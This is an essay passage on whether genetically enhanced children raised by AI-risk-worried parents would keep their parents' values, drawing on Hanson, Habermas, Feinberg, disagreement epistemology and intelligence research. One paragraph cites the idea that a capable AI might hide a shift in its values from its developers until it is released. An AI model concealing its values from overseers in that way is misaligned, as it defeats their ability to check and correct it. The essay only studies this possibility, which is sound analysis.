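Those mechanisms all concern something unusual about enhanced people or their circumstances. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, argues that descendants' values change even without such conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that we can infer little from the process that formed a mind about what it will want once circumstances change and it becomes far more powerful. Hanson replies that this reasoning would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. Some people told him that human desires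 are much less malleable than an AI's, but he sees little difference, because culture makes humans quite malleable.

In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson writes that during his lifetime religion, patriotism and militarism have declined greatly, parents have come to devote far more attention to their children, and people have become much more accepting of homosexuality. Americans won't give up their units of measurement, yet they let their deepest values change quickly, without anyone choosing the changes beforehand or checking them afterwards. Hanson says this happens because people copy whoever has prestige among their associates. He adds that his generation knew the arguments for the new values long ago and rejected them. If he is right, these changes count as value drift for many older people.

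In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Joe Carlsmith reads Hanson as saying that values changed mainly through competition, chance, and economic and technological change, and less through rational reflection. For Nora, this means her friends' heroes may influence her more than her parents' arguments do. If the most admired person in her circle founded an AI company, she will probably admire that person too.

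Hanson (2012), commenting on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, also claimed that values changed faster in periods when human capacities grew faster. He expected this to cause conflict between older people and their more powerful younger contemporaries. Strong enhancement would greatly increase capacity within a single generation, so on his view it should bring an unusually large change in values. The historical evidence for this is thin because it comes from a few great transitions, such as those to farming and industry, which changed how everyone lived as well as what they could do. Nora's enhancement would change her ability but leave her in the same society as her unenhanced classmates.

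Values may also have changed less than Hanson says. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz recounts an exchange in which someone named Katja raises this doubt, and Hanson answers with a list that includes gender, family, work and religion. Perhaps people still want the same basic things and have only changed their minds about how to get them. Hanson takes this possibility seriously and suggests that the constant value might be a wish for the respect of one's associates. That would do little to reassure a sponsor, because if the wish for respect is what lasts, Nora will keep her concern about AI only while the people around her respect it.

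Hanson's view also implies that sponsors should compare enhanced children with ordinary children of similar parents. Suppose a hundred couples who fear AI have ordinary children, and 60 of the children never take up the cause. Another hundred such couples have enhanced children, and 70 of those never take it up. Enhancement accounts for only ten of the 70, though the sponsors may blame it for all of them. The other 60 would have been lost anyway, to the same influences that draw ordinary children away from their parents' causes.

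### Does intelligence itself loosen a mind's goals?

The blogger bhauth has proposed a more direct connection between intelligence and changed values. Under this hypothesis, greater intelligence makes people diverge further from the goals evolution gave us, and human intelligence stopped increasing where the harm from further divergence would have outweighed the gain in ability. bhauth first presented the hypothesis in *AI self-improvement is possible* and returned to it in 2023 in *human intelligence may be alignment limited*.

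According to bhauth, humans have the longest childhood of any animal. A long childhood is a large evolutionary disadvantage, so it must bring some benefit. The benefit, bhauth argues, is that a child's mind partly builds itself, starting with simple systems, such as those for moving the limbs, which help to create more abstract ones. A new system's goals may differ slightly from those of the older system, and the more the mind builds, the further its goals can move.

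Older systems do keep some control. Hunger can make a woman who is trying to lose weight eat the cakes in front of her. But people also learn to fool these systems, as when a smoker tricks himself into smoking less. bhauth thinks humans have therefore moved much further than other animals from what evolution selected for. Instead of just having children, clever people build model railways, or LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves.

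bhauth sets this beside a rival hypothesis, that intelligence is limited because it requires a genome with very few errors and new mutations keep arising. The difference matters for enhancement. If mutations set the limit, a clinic could remove harmful variants and raise intelligence without loosening anyone's goals. If divergence sets the limit, strongly enhanced people would go further beyond what evolution shaped humans to want than anyone has so far.

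There are reasons to doubt the argument for divergence. A commenter suggests instead that human childhood is long because a baby born with a much larger brain would endanger its mother, so the brain has to do much of its growing after birth. bhauth also notes that the cleverest adults were usually quick as children. Slow development therefore goes with high ability when we compare humans with other species, but not when we compare humans with one another, as we do when we compare Nora with her parents.

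Even if bhauth is right that enhanced people would diverge further from evolution's goals, their parents have different goals. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants. Alignment research does no more to increase a person's descendants than building LIGO did, so an enhanced woman less bound by evolution's goals might be more willing to devote her life to the research. But evolution also gave people love for their families and distress at suffering, and her parents should worry that greater divergence might weaken those as well.

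### Arguments that undermine inherited values

Nora could also change her values because she has learned where they came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss how this might happen to a capable AI, and much of what they describe could happen to a person. In their example, you are sure that baobabs are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You have lost your justification for the belief, even though you haven't learned that it is false.

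An evolutionary debunking argument treats values in the same way. The reasoning is that natural selection shaped what we value and favours whatever helps creatures to reproduce, whether or not it is morally true, so we have no good reason to trust those values. Some philosophers use the argument against all moral values, and others only against particular ones. Jaquet uses it against ranking humans above other animals. De Lazari-Radek and Singer use it against selfishness but think it does not undermine impartial concern for everyone.

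What Nora came to value would depend on how far she took such arguments. If she followed de Lazari-Radek and Singer, she might care more than her parents do about strangers and future generations, and work harder to prevent extinction. But if she decided that putting humans first is only loyalty to her own group, she might decide the same about wanting humanity to survive, and see no loss in machines replacing it. Dale and Saad describe a similar case, in which an AI correctly rejects prejudice against other species as tribalism, but then also discards its beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

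They stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. When an argument threatens a very large part of what someone believes, rejecting it may be more reasonable than giving up the beliefs. But a bad argument can still change a person's values if she finds it convincing.

A person also has feelings that don't depend on how she explains them. Nora may conclude that natural selection explains why she loves her brother, and go on loving him as before. Concern for people who will live in a thousand years is easier to argue away, because it rests more on reasoning and less on feeling. It is also one of the concerns her parents most wanted her to have.

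Her own history gives her another argument of this kind. When she learns why her parents chose her embryo, she may ask how her belief in the danger differs from the belief about baobabs. Her parents can tell her to examine the evidence herself, and if it is good, her belief will be justified again. But many claims about advanced AI can't yet be tested, so she would have to rely on her judgment of which arguments are sound, and her parents trained that judgment.

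They might want to keep such arguments from her. Dale and Saad think this would fail with a capable AI, because the premises are scattered through everything it needs to learn, and because it might notice that someone had hidden the arguments and infer that they were good. An AI might also conceal a change in its values until its developers had released it. Dale and Saad compare this to a child in a strict religious home who sets her doubts aside until she reaches a place where she can think freely. Nora could do the same, and her parents might first hear of her doubts when she turned down the alignment group.

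## The case that enhanced people should not be bound to their sponsors' views

Even if Nora's parents could make sure that she kept their views, they might have good reason not to. Her life is her own, and they may have no right to decide its purpose before she is born. Also, if she becomes a better judge of AI than her parents and tells them they are wrong, perhaps they should believe her.

### The designed child

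The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes the best-known moral objection in *The Future of Human Nature*, which appeared in English in 2003. He thinks parents who choose a child's genes gain a power over her that ordinary parents lack. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* quotes him as saying that the designer changes the conditions in which another person's identity forms "in an asymmetrical and irrevocable way". Nora can never choose her parents' genes as they chose hers.

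Pugh (2015), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, finds two separate arguments in Habermas's book, one of which concerns parents' expectations. Parents choose a trait because they hope the child will do something with it, and they later expect her to do it. Habermas worries about "dissonant cases", in which she wants something else. Most teenagers can reject their parents' plans and feel that they have got away from them. But a girl whose parents chose her talent for mathematics carries the result of their plan in her own body, so Habermas thinks she will find it much harder to believe that she is free to refuse.

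The other argument concerns what Habermas calls natality, the fact of being born. He thinks people can see their lives as their own only if something about them came before other people's influence. Ordinarily that is the genome, which nobody chose. Parents and teachers shape the child afterwards, but she can think of herself as someone who was already there for them to shape. If her parents' values also shaped her genome, she has no such starting point. She may also stop feeling equal to people whom nobody designed.

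Habermas does not assume that genes determine what a person does. He would object even if Nora's parents only selected an embryo without altering it, since according to *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* he opposes both selection and enhancement when the purpose is not medical. But selection weakens Nora's complaint. If her parents had picked another embryo, they would have had a different child, so they did not take away a life that she would otherwise have led. She can still object to what they expected of her afterwards.

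Pugh gives several reasons to doubt the argument from natality. Habermas permits genetic changes that prevent terrible diseases, because he thinks anyone would consent to them. But these changes also replace chance with somebody's choice. If people need an unchosen genome to see themselves as authors of their lives, then a child whose doctors removed a fatal disease before birth could not see herself that way either. Parents also influence a child in the womb through what the mother eats or the music they play, and nobody thinks this stops the child from regarding her life as her own. Pugh suggests that people become the authors of their lives later, when they are old enough to examine their values, which Nora can do whoever picked her genes.

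### The reply from ordinary parenting

The argument from expectations faces a different reply, that all parents shape their children without consent. They choose the child's first language, her religion, her school and the town she grows up in. Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler compare genetic choices with these ordinary ones in *From Chance to Choice* (2000). If parents may hire a tutor to make a child cleverer, the reply goes, they may also choose a genome that has the same effect.

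Habermas answers that a child can argue with a tutor. Parents who make their daughter practise give her reasons, which she can dispute then or later. She has no such exchange with the people who choose her genome. Pugh replies that much of upbringing, such as the choice of a baby's first language, involves no exchange either. He also cites Bostrom's point that our descendants will probably have better technology than we do, and may be able to undo what we chose. A commenter on *The principle of genomic liberty* similarly argues that methods of editing adults would have decades to improve during an engineered child's lifetime.

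Pugh doesn't think that being able to reverse an enhancement removes the worry. The child would have to live with the trait until she was old enough to consent to removing it, and she might be afraid to tell her parents that she was unhappy, especially if they had paid a lot for it. Reversal also seems beside the point for intelligence, since Nora would probably want to reject her parents' plan for her ability, not lose the ability itself.

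McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, notes that C. S. Lewis and the theologian Paul Ramsey had the same fear of determining a child's future in advance. He tries to explain why so many people find these objections compelling, but concludes that the objections fail.

Buchanan and his co-authors also suggest that some traits are general purpose means, "useful and valuable in carrying out nearly any plan of life". Their example is a good memory, and Pugh adds intelligence. Parents can choose such a trait without having a particular life in mind for their child, and it is unlikely to get in her way. Habermas doubts that parents can know a trait won't be a burden, since a person with a brilliant memory may be unable to forget things she would rather forget. Pugh answers that parents are never certain how anything will affect a child. Bedtime stories might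 conceivably make her miserable, but parents are justified in reading them because they have good reason to think the stories help.

### Does intelligence open a future that a purpose closes?

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a simpler test in his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*. Adults have rights that a small child cannot yet use, such as the right to choose a religion or an occupation. Feinberg thought parents hold these rights in trust and can violate them years before the child is able to use them. A baby cannot walk, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to walk down the street. Similarly, parents who prepare a daughter for only one way of life take away choices she would have had at twenty. Feinberg discussed Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

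This test depends on how many lives are still possible for the child when she grows up, regardless of who chose her genes. So Feinberg gives Nora's parents no reason to avoid having a clever child, but he does give them a reason not to raise her on a remote estate where every lesson is about AI and every adult belongs to the movement.

In *Regulating genetic engineering guided by human dignity, not genetic essentialism*, Gregg (2021) defines human dignity as decisional autonomy, a person's ability to make her own choices, and says the present generation holds it in trust for people who do not yet exist. He would allow a genetic change to an embryo only if we could reasonably expect the future person to agree to it in retrospect. He also wants to protect the capacities that choosing requires, such as understanding facts, reasoning, and communicating decisions.

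Greater intelligence would strengthen most of those capacities, yet Gregg limits editing to the prevention of disease. He holds that a duty not to harm someone's interests does not require advancing them as far as possible. He also puts the welfare of the future person ahead of the interests of science or society, which counts against sponsors who want enhanced children to solve a problem for society. The sponsors could reply that an AI disaster would kill the child too, but this gives Nora an interest in somebody solving alignment, not necessarily in spending her own life on it.

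Suppose two couples implant genetically identical embryos. One couple wants a bright child. The other wants an alignment researcher, and tells their daughter so when she is ten. At twenty-five the two women are equally able, but only the second will disappoint her parents if she becomes a cellist. Since the women have the same genes, the second must be less free because of her parents' expectations, not her ability.

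Other writers also think parents' expectations do most of the harm. An article in New Humanist argues that the biggest obstacle to the child's self-determination is likely to be parents who believe they have ordered a particular kind of person. Even a couple who used the embryo screening on sale in 2026 could come to believe this, despite the screening's small effect. *Genetic enhancement as care or as domination?* (2005) asks parents to moderate their expectations.

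Raising a child's intelligence mostly gives her more options in life, unlike choosing her purpose, which mostly takes options away. But ability can also limit a person's freedom. Pugh, following the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, notes that more options do not always give a person more autonomy. A woman with a hundred careers open to her is not very free if she wants only something else and believes she is not allowed to have it.

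Rare ability can also create obligations that nobody planned. If a child is drowning and only one person on the beach can swim, that person isn't free to keep reading her book. Suppose Nora believes that AI may kill everyone and that she is one of a few hundred people able to prevent it. She may feel she has no right to play the cello, even if her parents have never told her so. Her parents contributed to this pressure by giving her a rare ability, even though they didn't choose her purpose. The pressure would ease as more people became equally able.

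### What genomic liberty would permit

In *The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen proposes that parents should have a right to choose their children's genomes, with few exceptions. He means a right against state interference, and compares it to freedom of speech. Someone can defend a neighbour's legal right to say something and still think it was wrong to say it. Similarly, a government that accepted the principle would leave Nora's parents alone, but their friends could still tell them they had chosen badly.

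The principle would protect a wide range of parents' choices. Benson-Tilsen's "altruistic liberty" covers parents' choices to have a child who will benefit others. His example is a child more likely to contribute to important scientific advances, which is almost exactly what Nora's parents wanted. His "propagative liberty" lets parents pass on their own traits, including being politically conservative or liberal, and God-fearing or atheistic. So if anybody found genetic variants that made people more inclined to worry about AI, parents who worried about it would have a strong right to choose them.

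He makes an exception for genomic choices that would permanently prevent a child from telling others what is in her mind. A state could ban parents from making a child so obedient that she could say only what she had been told to say. His reason is that society will learn from the people who grew up with these choices which ones were harmful. If many of them wish their parents had chosen differently, later parents and clinics can take notice, and legislators may sometimes act.

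Parents can have a legal right to choose a child's genes and also a moral duty to let her decide what to do with her life. This position conflicts with Habermas's view. Metapsychology's *The Future of Human Nature* explains that he wants the state to prevent genetic enhancement. The position fits better with Feinberg's view.

Benson-Tilsen's argument counts more against a sponsoring movement than against a single couple. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, he suggests that the core of eugenics was the belief that some traits are good and affect everybody, so we should make sure children are born with them. He thinks parents should decide for their own children, and that people should not make reproductive aims collective unless it is absolutely necessary. A couple who want their child to be a scientist are making their own choice, but a movement that pays a thousand couples to produce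 scientists for its cause is pursuing a collective aim, even if every couple is willing. Its members might say that the danger from AI makes this necessary, but then the case for using children in this way depends on their being right about AI.

### When a more capable successor disagrees

Suppose Nora, at thirty, tells her parents they are wrong about AI. She has read everything they have read and understands it better. How much should her disagreement change their minds?

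Philosophers who write about disagreement often begin with two equally reliable people. In David Christensen's example, two friends work out each person's equal share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their answer. Neither can reasonably conclude that the other made the mistake just because their answers differ, since that assumes their own answer is right.

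Adam Elga gives a rule that also covers people who are not equals. Before you learn what another person thinks, you can estimate how likely you are to be right if the two of you disagree. If you then do disagree, that estimate is how confident you should be. For the two friends, the estimate is one half. But Nora's parents chose her embryo because they thought an abler person would judge these questions better than they could. Before her birth, they would presumably have said that if they disagreed with her about AI, she would probably be right. By Elga's rule, they should still think so now that they do disagree.

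Sponsors may also have hoped, as Benson-Tilsen does, that very able people would see the danger for themselves. But if they expect able people to see a real danger, they must count it as evidence against the danger when able people look carefully and do not see it.

Nora's parents have some replies. Elga thinks that messy disputes are different from restaurant bills. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so neither regarded the other as an equally good judge to begin with. Nora and her parents might disagree about how far to trust an untested argument, how machines learn, and which experts to believe. If they set all of this aside, they have little left by which to judge who is more reliable about AI. They would still know that Nora is more intelligent, but, as Wei Dai warns, very intelligent people can be overconfident. Thomas Kelly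 objects to rules like Elga's on the grounds that the quality of the original reasons matters too. If her parents' evidence really was excellent, Nora's disagreement should move them less, though people with poor evidence often think it is excellent.

All of this applies only if Nora rejects the claim that AI is dangerous. If she has taken up the cello, or would not mind machines replacing humanity, her parents have learned nothing about how dangerous AI is.

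### What is a child's agreement worth?

Agreement is evidence too, but its strength depends on how the person came to agree. In an example with invented numbers, a movement is 80 percent confident that advanced AI would be disastrous, which is odds of 4 to 1. Its members ask an outsider who gets such questions right 75 percent of the time.

The outsider has a 75 percent chance of agreeing with the claim if it is true and a 25 percent chance if it is false. Agreement is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by three, making them 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. Disagreement is three times as likely if the claim is false, so it divides the odds by three, making them 4 to 3, or about 57 percent.

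Now the members put the claim to a young woman they raised to agree with them. She is intelligent and looks at the evidence, so her answer depends partly on whether the claim is true. If it is true she agrees 95 percent of the time, and if it is false she agrees 85 percent of the time. Her agreement multiplies the odds by only 95/85, or about 1.12, which raises the movement's confidence from 80 percent to about 82. It would take about ten such people, each deciding independently, to provide as much support as one outsider's agreement.

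But she dissents 5 percent of the time if the claim is true and 15 percent of the time if it is false. This is the same one-to-three ratio as the outsider's, so her dissent also lowers the movement's confidence to about 57 percent.

The same calculation works for other people the movement might ask:

| Who gives the opinion | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after dissent |
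|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outsider | 75% | 25% | 92% | 57% |
| Child raised to agree | 95% | 85% | 82% | 57% |
| Much abler outsider | 95% | 5% | 99% | 17% |
| Child who rebels against most of what her parents believe | 25% | 20% | 83% | 79% |
| Well-paid employee of an AI company | 40% | 10% | 94% | 73% |

The rebel's dissent counts for very little, because she would probably have dissented anyway. The employee's dissent counts for less than the outsider's, because her salary gives her a reason to think that AI is safe. If she agrees that AI is dangerous, the movement should take her agreement seriously, because she agrees in spite of her salary.

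Nora's parents could therefore fairly dismiss her dissent if they had good reason to think she was rebelling or protecting her income, but not just because she dissented. A movement that counts every enhanced person who agrees as confirmation, and explains away everyone who disagrees as a case of value drift, can only become more confident.

A movement that raises the people who judge its claims also gets fewer warnings when it is wrong. If the claim is false, the outsider says so 75 percent of the time, but the woman raised to agree says so only 15 percent of the time. If her upbringing made her agree whether or not the claim was true, the movement would learn nothing from her agreement. The percentages for her are deliberately extreme, and real parents may have much less influence over what their children conclude. But the more influence they have, the less they can learn from their children's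 agreement.

Several dissenters are stronger evidence than one if they reach their views independently. Three independent outsiders who all disagreed would lower the movement's confidence from 80 percent to about 13 percent. If two of them had copied the third, confidence should fall only to 57 percent.

Sponsors who accept all of this might still prefer loyal children, because they think the world needs alignment researchers more than critics. That would be reasonable if everyone knew what work to do. But if a researcher would have approved of her movement's solution anyway, her approval doesn't help its members judge whether it is safe.

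### Beliefs owed to upbringing

G. A. Cohen described the same problem from the believer's side in his essay *Paradoxes of Conviction*. He chose to study philosophy at Oxford rather than Harvard. At Oxford, most students of his generation accepted a sharp distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. At Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, most students rejected it. Cohen accepted it, but realised he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. The Harvard students were as able as he was and knew the same arguments. This disturbed him, but he went on believing in the distinction. He had a similar difficulty with the political convictions he owed to his communist childhood in Montreal.

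Nora could be in this position even if she agrees with her parents. If she would probably think AI was safe had the couple next door raised her, the fact that she finds her parents' arguments convincing is only weak evidence that they are right. Unlike Cohen, she may be able to find and ask people who are as capable as she is and were not raised to hold either view. Her parents would help both her and themselves if they taught her how to weigh evidence and let her meet the best critics of their conclusion.

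This also affects Benson-Tilsen's safeguard, which depends on what enhanced people say about the choices their parents made. If a movement's children grow up hearing that they are lucky and important because their parents chose them to save the world, many will say they are glad of it, and some will be right. But the movement's critics could not learn much from this, because the children might have said the same if the choice had harmed them. Benson-Tilsen would let the state intervene if parents used genes to make a child incapable of complaining, but his principle does not cover parents who get the same result through upbringing.

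## Do more intelligent people believe and value different things?

Differences of 30 or 40 IQ points between people are common, and strong enhancement would add about as much. If greater intelligence changed what people believe or care about, psychologists should find some sign of it when they compare more and less intelligent people. But people who differ in intelligence usually also have different parents, schools and incomes, any of which could explain differences in their beliefs and values.

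### Religion

Psychologists have studied how intelligence relates to religion since 1928. *The Negative Intelligence–Religiosity Relation* (Zuckerman, Li and colleagues, 2019) pooled 83 studies, which had more than 110,000 participants in total, according to PsyPost's *Meta-analysis of 83 studies produces very strong evidence for a negative relationship* (2019). Among college students and other adults, the correlation between intelligence and religious belief was between −0.20 and −0.23. A correlation of 0 would mean that the two were unrelated, and −1 that the more intelligent of two people was always the less religious.

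*Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* (Dürlinger and Pietschnig, 2022) pooled 89 studies of about 200,000 people and found a correlation of −0.14 between intelligence and religiosity. This average is probably weaker partly because it includes schoolchildren, among whom the link is weaker, and studies that measured churchgoing instead of belief. Dürlinger and Pietschnig tried 192 reasonable ways of combining the studies, and all 135 statistically significant results were negative, so the direction of the link hardly depends on the method.

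The size of the link is less certain. *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings* (Dürlinger and Pietschnig, 2026) extended the analysis to 126 samples and again found a correlation of −0.14. One correction for studies that may have gone unpublished lowered this to −0.08, while other methods gave −0.16 or −0.17. The correlation was about −0.20 in studies that used nine or more subtests of ability and −0.12 in studies that used only one. This suggests that the link involves general intelligence rather than a narrow skill, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

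The same paper examined a survey of 12,686 Americans born between 1957 and 1964. Scores on the main ability test barely predicted how often people went to church, and those who did better on its mathematics knowledge section went slightly more often. Of the test's ten sections, the one on cars and workshops had the strongest negative correlation with churchgoing, −0.15. That may have more to do with sex than with intelligence, because men scored much higher than women on that section and went to church less.

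The link could mean different things for Nora depending on its cause. *Do Religiosity and Spirituality Differ in Their Relationship with Crystallized Intelligence* lists several possible explanations, including that intelligent people tend to rely less on intuition and more on analysis, which can weaken religious belief. If so, Nora would examine her parents' claims about AI in the same way and keep the ones that held up. Another explanation is that religion gives people a sense of control and a consistent picture of the world, which very able people can more easily get elsewhere.

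A third explanation, which should worry sponsors more, is that intelligent people may conform less, so they are more likely to drop whatever the people around them believe. In a devout town, a clever daughter would be more likely to leave the church. In Nora's home, everyone believes that AI may kill humanity, so her intelligence would make her more likely to give up that belief, whether or not it was true. Dürlinger and Pietschnig think their results fit both the analytic and conformity explanations, and we can't tell from correlations alone how much each contributes.

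### Politics

Social and economic views should be considered separately, because someone can want both strict punishment for criminals and high taxes on the rich. In 2015, Emma Onraet and colleagues pooled 67 studies of about 84,000 people and found a correlation of −0.20 between cognitive ability and right-wing attitudes. Most of these attitudes were social, such as respect for authority and attachment to tradition. In 2022, Alexander Jedinger and Axel Burger pooled 20 studies of economic views and found a correlation of +0.07 between cognitive ability and conservative views. So more intelligent people tend to be more liberal on social questions and very slightly more conservative on economic ones.

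The economic result may partly reflect income, since more intelligent people earn more on average and would pay more of any new tax. The social result overlaps with the one on religion. *Conservative Syndrome could help explain link between religiosity and lower intelligence* (Dolan, 2018) reports research in which social conservatism helped to explain why religious people scored lower on tests of ability. The two correlations are therefore partly the same finding, and sponsors would be double-counting if they treated them as separate signs that intelligence changes people.

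These studies also don't show that intelligence leads people towards socially liberal views in particular. As Hanson argues, people copy whoever has prestige among their associates. In most of the countries where psychologists do these studies, highly educated people are socially liberal, and intelligent people spend more of their lives among them. The same correlation would appear if intelligent people just noticed sooner which opinions earned respect, and in another century it might have been negative.

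### How much do the groups overlap?

All these correlations are small. Suppose someone picks two strangers at random and bets that the more intelligent one will be the less religious. If both traits follow a bell curve, the chance of winning is

½ + arcsin(|r|) / π

where r is the correlation. With a correlation of −0.14, the bet wins about 54 times in 100, when tossing a coin would win 50. The last column of the table gives the change that 45 extra IQ points would bring if intelligence caused the whole correlation and the trend continued in a straight line. Neither assumption is safe.

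| Attitude | Correlation with intelligence | Pairs out of 100 that fit the trend | Change for 45 more IQ points, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief, Zuckerman and colleagues | −0.20 to −0.23 | 56 to 57 | 0.6 to 0.7 lower |
| Religiosity, Dürlinger and Pietschnig | −0.14 | 54 | 0.4 lower |
| The same, with the largest correction | −0.08 | 53 | 0.2 lower |
| Right-wing attitudes, mostly social, Onraet and colleagues | −0.20 | 56 | 0.6 lower |
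| Conservative economic views, Jedinger and Burger | +0.07 | 52 | 0.2 higher |

A fall of 0.4 standard deviations would make a typical enhanced person less religious than about two thirds of the population, but about a third of enhanced people would still be more religious than the average person. Miron Zuckerman told PsyPost that the effect is small, that other factors also explain why people are religious, and that intelligence is an imperfect predictor of how religious any one person is.

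A sponsor with a large cohort might notice a shift of this size, but Nora's parents could not use it to predict what their daughter would believe. The studies measure beliefs about God, authority and taxes. They do not show that intelligent people love their children more or less than others do, and that love is closer to the ordinary human concern the parents most need Nora to have.

### Does ability protect against biased reasoning?

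Enhanced people would converge on the truth only if their greater ability corrected errors faster than it produced excuses for them. Psychologists have tested something close to this by studying myside bias, the tendency to look for, weigh and produce evidence in ways that favour what one already thinks. In 2013 Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the research and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence.

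In one experiment, American students read about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78 percent thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that the car was American, a Ford Explorer, and that Germany was considering a ban. Only about 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. Students with high scores on the university entrance test favoured their own country's car about as much as students with lower scores.

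Stanovich and West had also asked more than 1,400 university students to judge disputed factual claims related to their own lives. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that secondhand smoke is harmful. Across eight such comparisons, the pair found very little evidence that more able students were less biased. In earlier work by David Perkins and colleagues, people with higher IQs thought of more arguments for their own side of a question but not for the other side.

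Intelligence does help on many tests of reasoning, especially when people are told to set their own opinions aside. Intelligent people can often reason fairly when prompted, so it's important for Nora's parents to teach her to look for the other side's case. She probably won't do it just because she is intelligent. But the participants in these studies were students, most of them within a fairly narrow range of ability, so the results can't rule out the hope Yudkowsky and Soares have for people a step or two beyond Einstein.

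Dan Kahan and colleagues reported something worse, that ability might make people more biased. They showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results. In one version the results came from an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to do harm, since 75 percent of those who used it got better, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't. Many people instead see that 223 users got better and conclude that the cream works. People who were better with numbers were more likely to avoid this mistake.

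Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and in cities that had not. This time, politics affected the answers. Among people who were poor with numbers, those whose political side was supported by the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose side was not. Among people who were good with numbers, the gap was 45 points. Kahan's explanation is that everyone tends to accept the easy answer when they like it and look harder when they don't, but only people who are good with numbers can then find the mistake.

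If true, this would be bad news for sponsors, because an enhanced researcher at an AI company could find the flaw in every argument for stopping and miss the flaws in the arguments for going on. But two later studies cast doubt on the result. When Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, participants again did better when the correct answer suited their politics, but the more numerate ones did not clearly show more of this bias than others. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative American sample.

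It may also be wrong to call this behaviour biased. Someone with good reasons to think that handgun bans reduce crime should be suspicious of a table that suggests the opposite, just as a doctor would double-check a trial in which aspirin caused headaches. On balance, the experiments don't give sponsors good reason to think that ability makes people either more biased or much less biased.

### What do exceptionally able people do with their lives?

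In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. He looked for gifted children by giving a university entrance test to pupils aged about twelve or thirteen. His successors have followed more than 5,000 of them into adulthood.

In 2014, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 people who had been in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning in the 1970s. Four decades later, 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 percent were top executives at large or well-known companies, and 2.4 percent were lawyers at major firms or organisations. Between them they had 681 patents and had published 85 books and more than 7,500 academic articles. They had achieved far more than most people, in many different fields.

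The same researchers followed 320 people who as children had been in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, equivalent to an IQ of about 156. By age 38, 44 percent of them had doctorates, compared with about 2 percent of Americans. Of all the groups anyone has studied, this one is the closest to a cohort of strongly enhanced people. Its members did not all end up working on the same problem, but nobody had raised them to do so.

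The participants' careers depended partly on which of their abilities were strongest. Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared the test scores of 2,409 participants with their careers about 25 years later. Those who were relatively better at mathematics were more likely to hold patents and publish in science, and those who were relatively better with words were more likely to write books and work in the humanities. So a clinic that raised one kind of ability more than another might influence which careers appealed to the children, even if it didn't change their values.

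John Achter and colleagues found that questionnaires about interests and values that participants completed as young teenagers improved predictions of what they would study ten years later, even after accounting for ability. In the 2014 report, all the participants had been in the top 1 percent in ability, but on average the men gave more weight to full-time work and high pay, and the women to time for family and community.

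This means Nora's parents could learn something about her future from a questionnaire at thirteen that they could not learn from an IQ test. Intelligence leaves much of a person's future undetermined. Stanley designed his study to find and develop talent, so it offers little evidence on whether very able children stay loyal to their parents' causes.

### The millions who do not work on AI risk

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* objects that almost none of the millions of people with an IQ above 145 work on AI risk. This objection relies on the same kind of evidence. The commenter is probably Wei Dai, since someone replied with a question about past colleagues in cryptography.

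He concludes that intelligence does surprisingly little for strategic competence, by which he roughly means the ability to see which problems matter most and what would help with them. If that is mainly what humanity lacks, more intelligent people would not supply it, and they might create new strategic problems faster than anyone could handle the old ones. As further evidence, he notes that it took a long time for anyone to write down quite obvious strategic arguments about AI.

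Dai first estimated that 11 million people have an IQ above 145. He assumed that IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 worldwide, which would put about one person in 740 above 145. The reply points out that test-makers set the average at 100 using rich, healthy countries. If the world average were 90, only about a million people would be above 145. Dai's later estimates, calculated by region, ranged from about 6 to 7.5 million. All of these estimates are rough, but even the lowest leaves many people for Dai to explain.

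The objection compares the number of able people working on AI risk with the number who could be, but it does not compare able people with everyone else. Suppose that 2,000 people work on AI risk and that 500 of them have IQs above 145 (both numbers are invented). If seven million people have IQs that high, about 1 in 14,000 of them works on AI risk. The other 1,500 workers come from the remaining eight billion people, which is about 1 in 5 million. Able people would then be nearly 400 times as likely as everyone else to work on AI risk, even though almost none of them did.

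Those figures cannot show that intelligence made people care about AI. Employers in this field look for mathematicians and programmers, so they would hire very able people even if ability had no effect on anyone's priorities. But the figures do show that intelligence could have a large effect without contradicting what Dai observes. Going from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 14,000 would be a very large improvement for a sponsor, but a cohort of 10,000 enhanced people who behaved like today's able people would probably produce one recruit or none.

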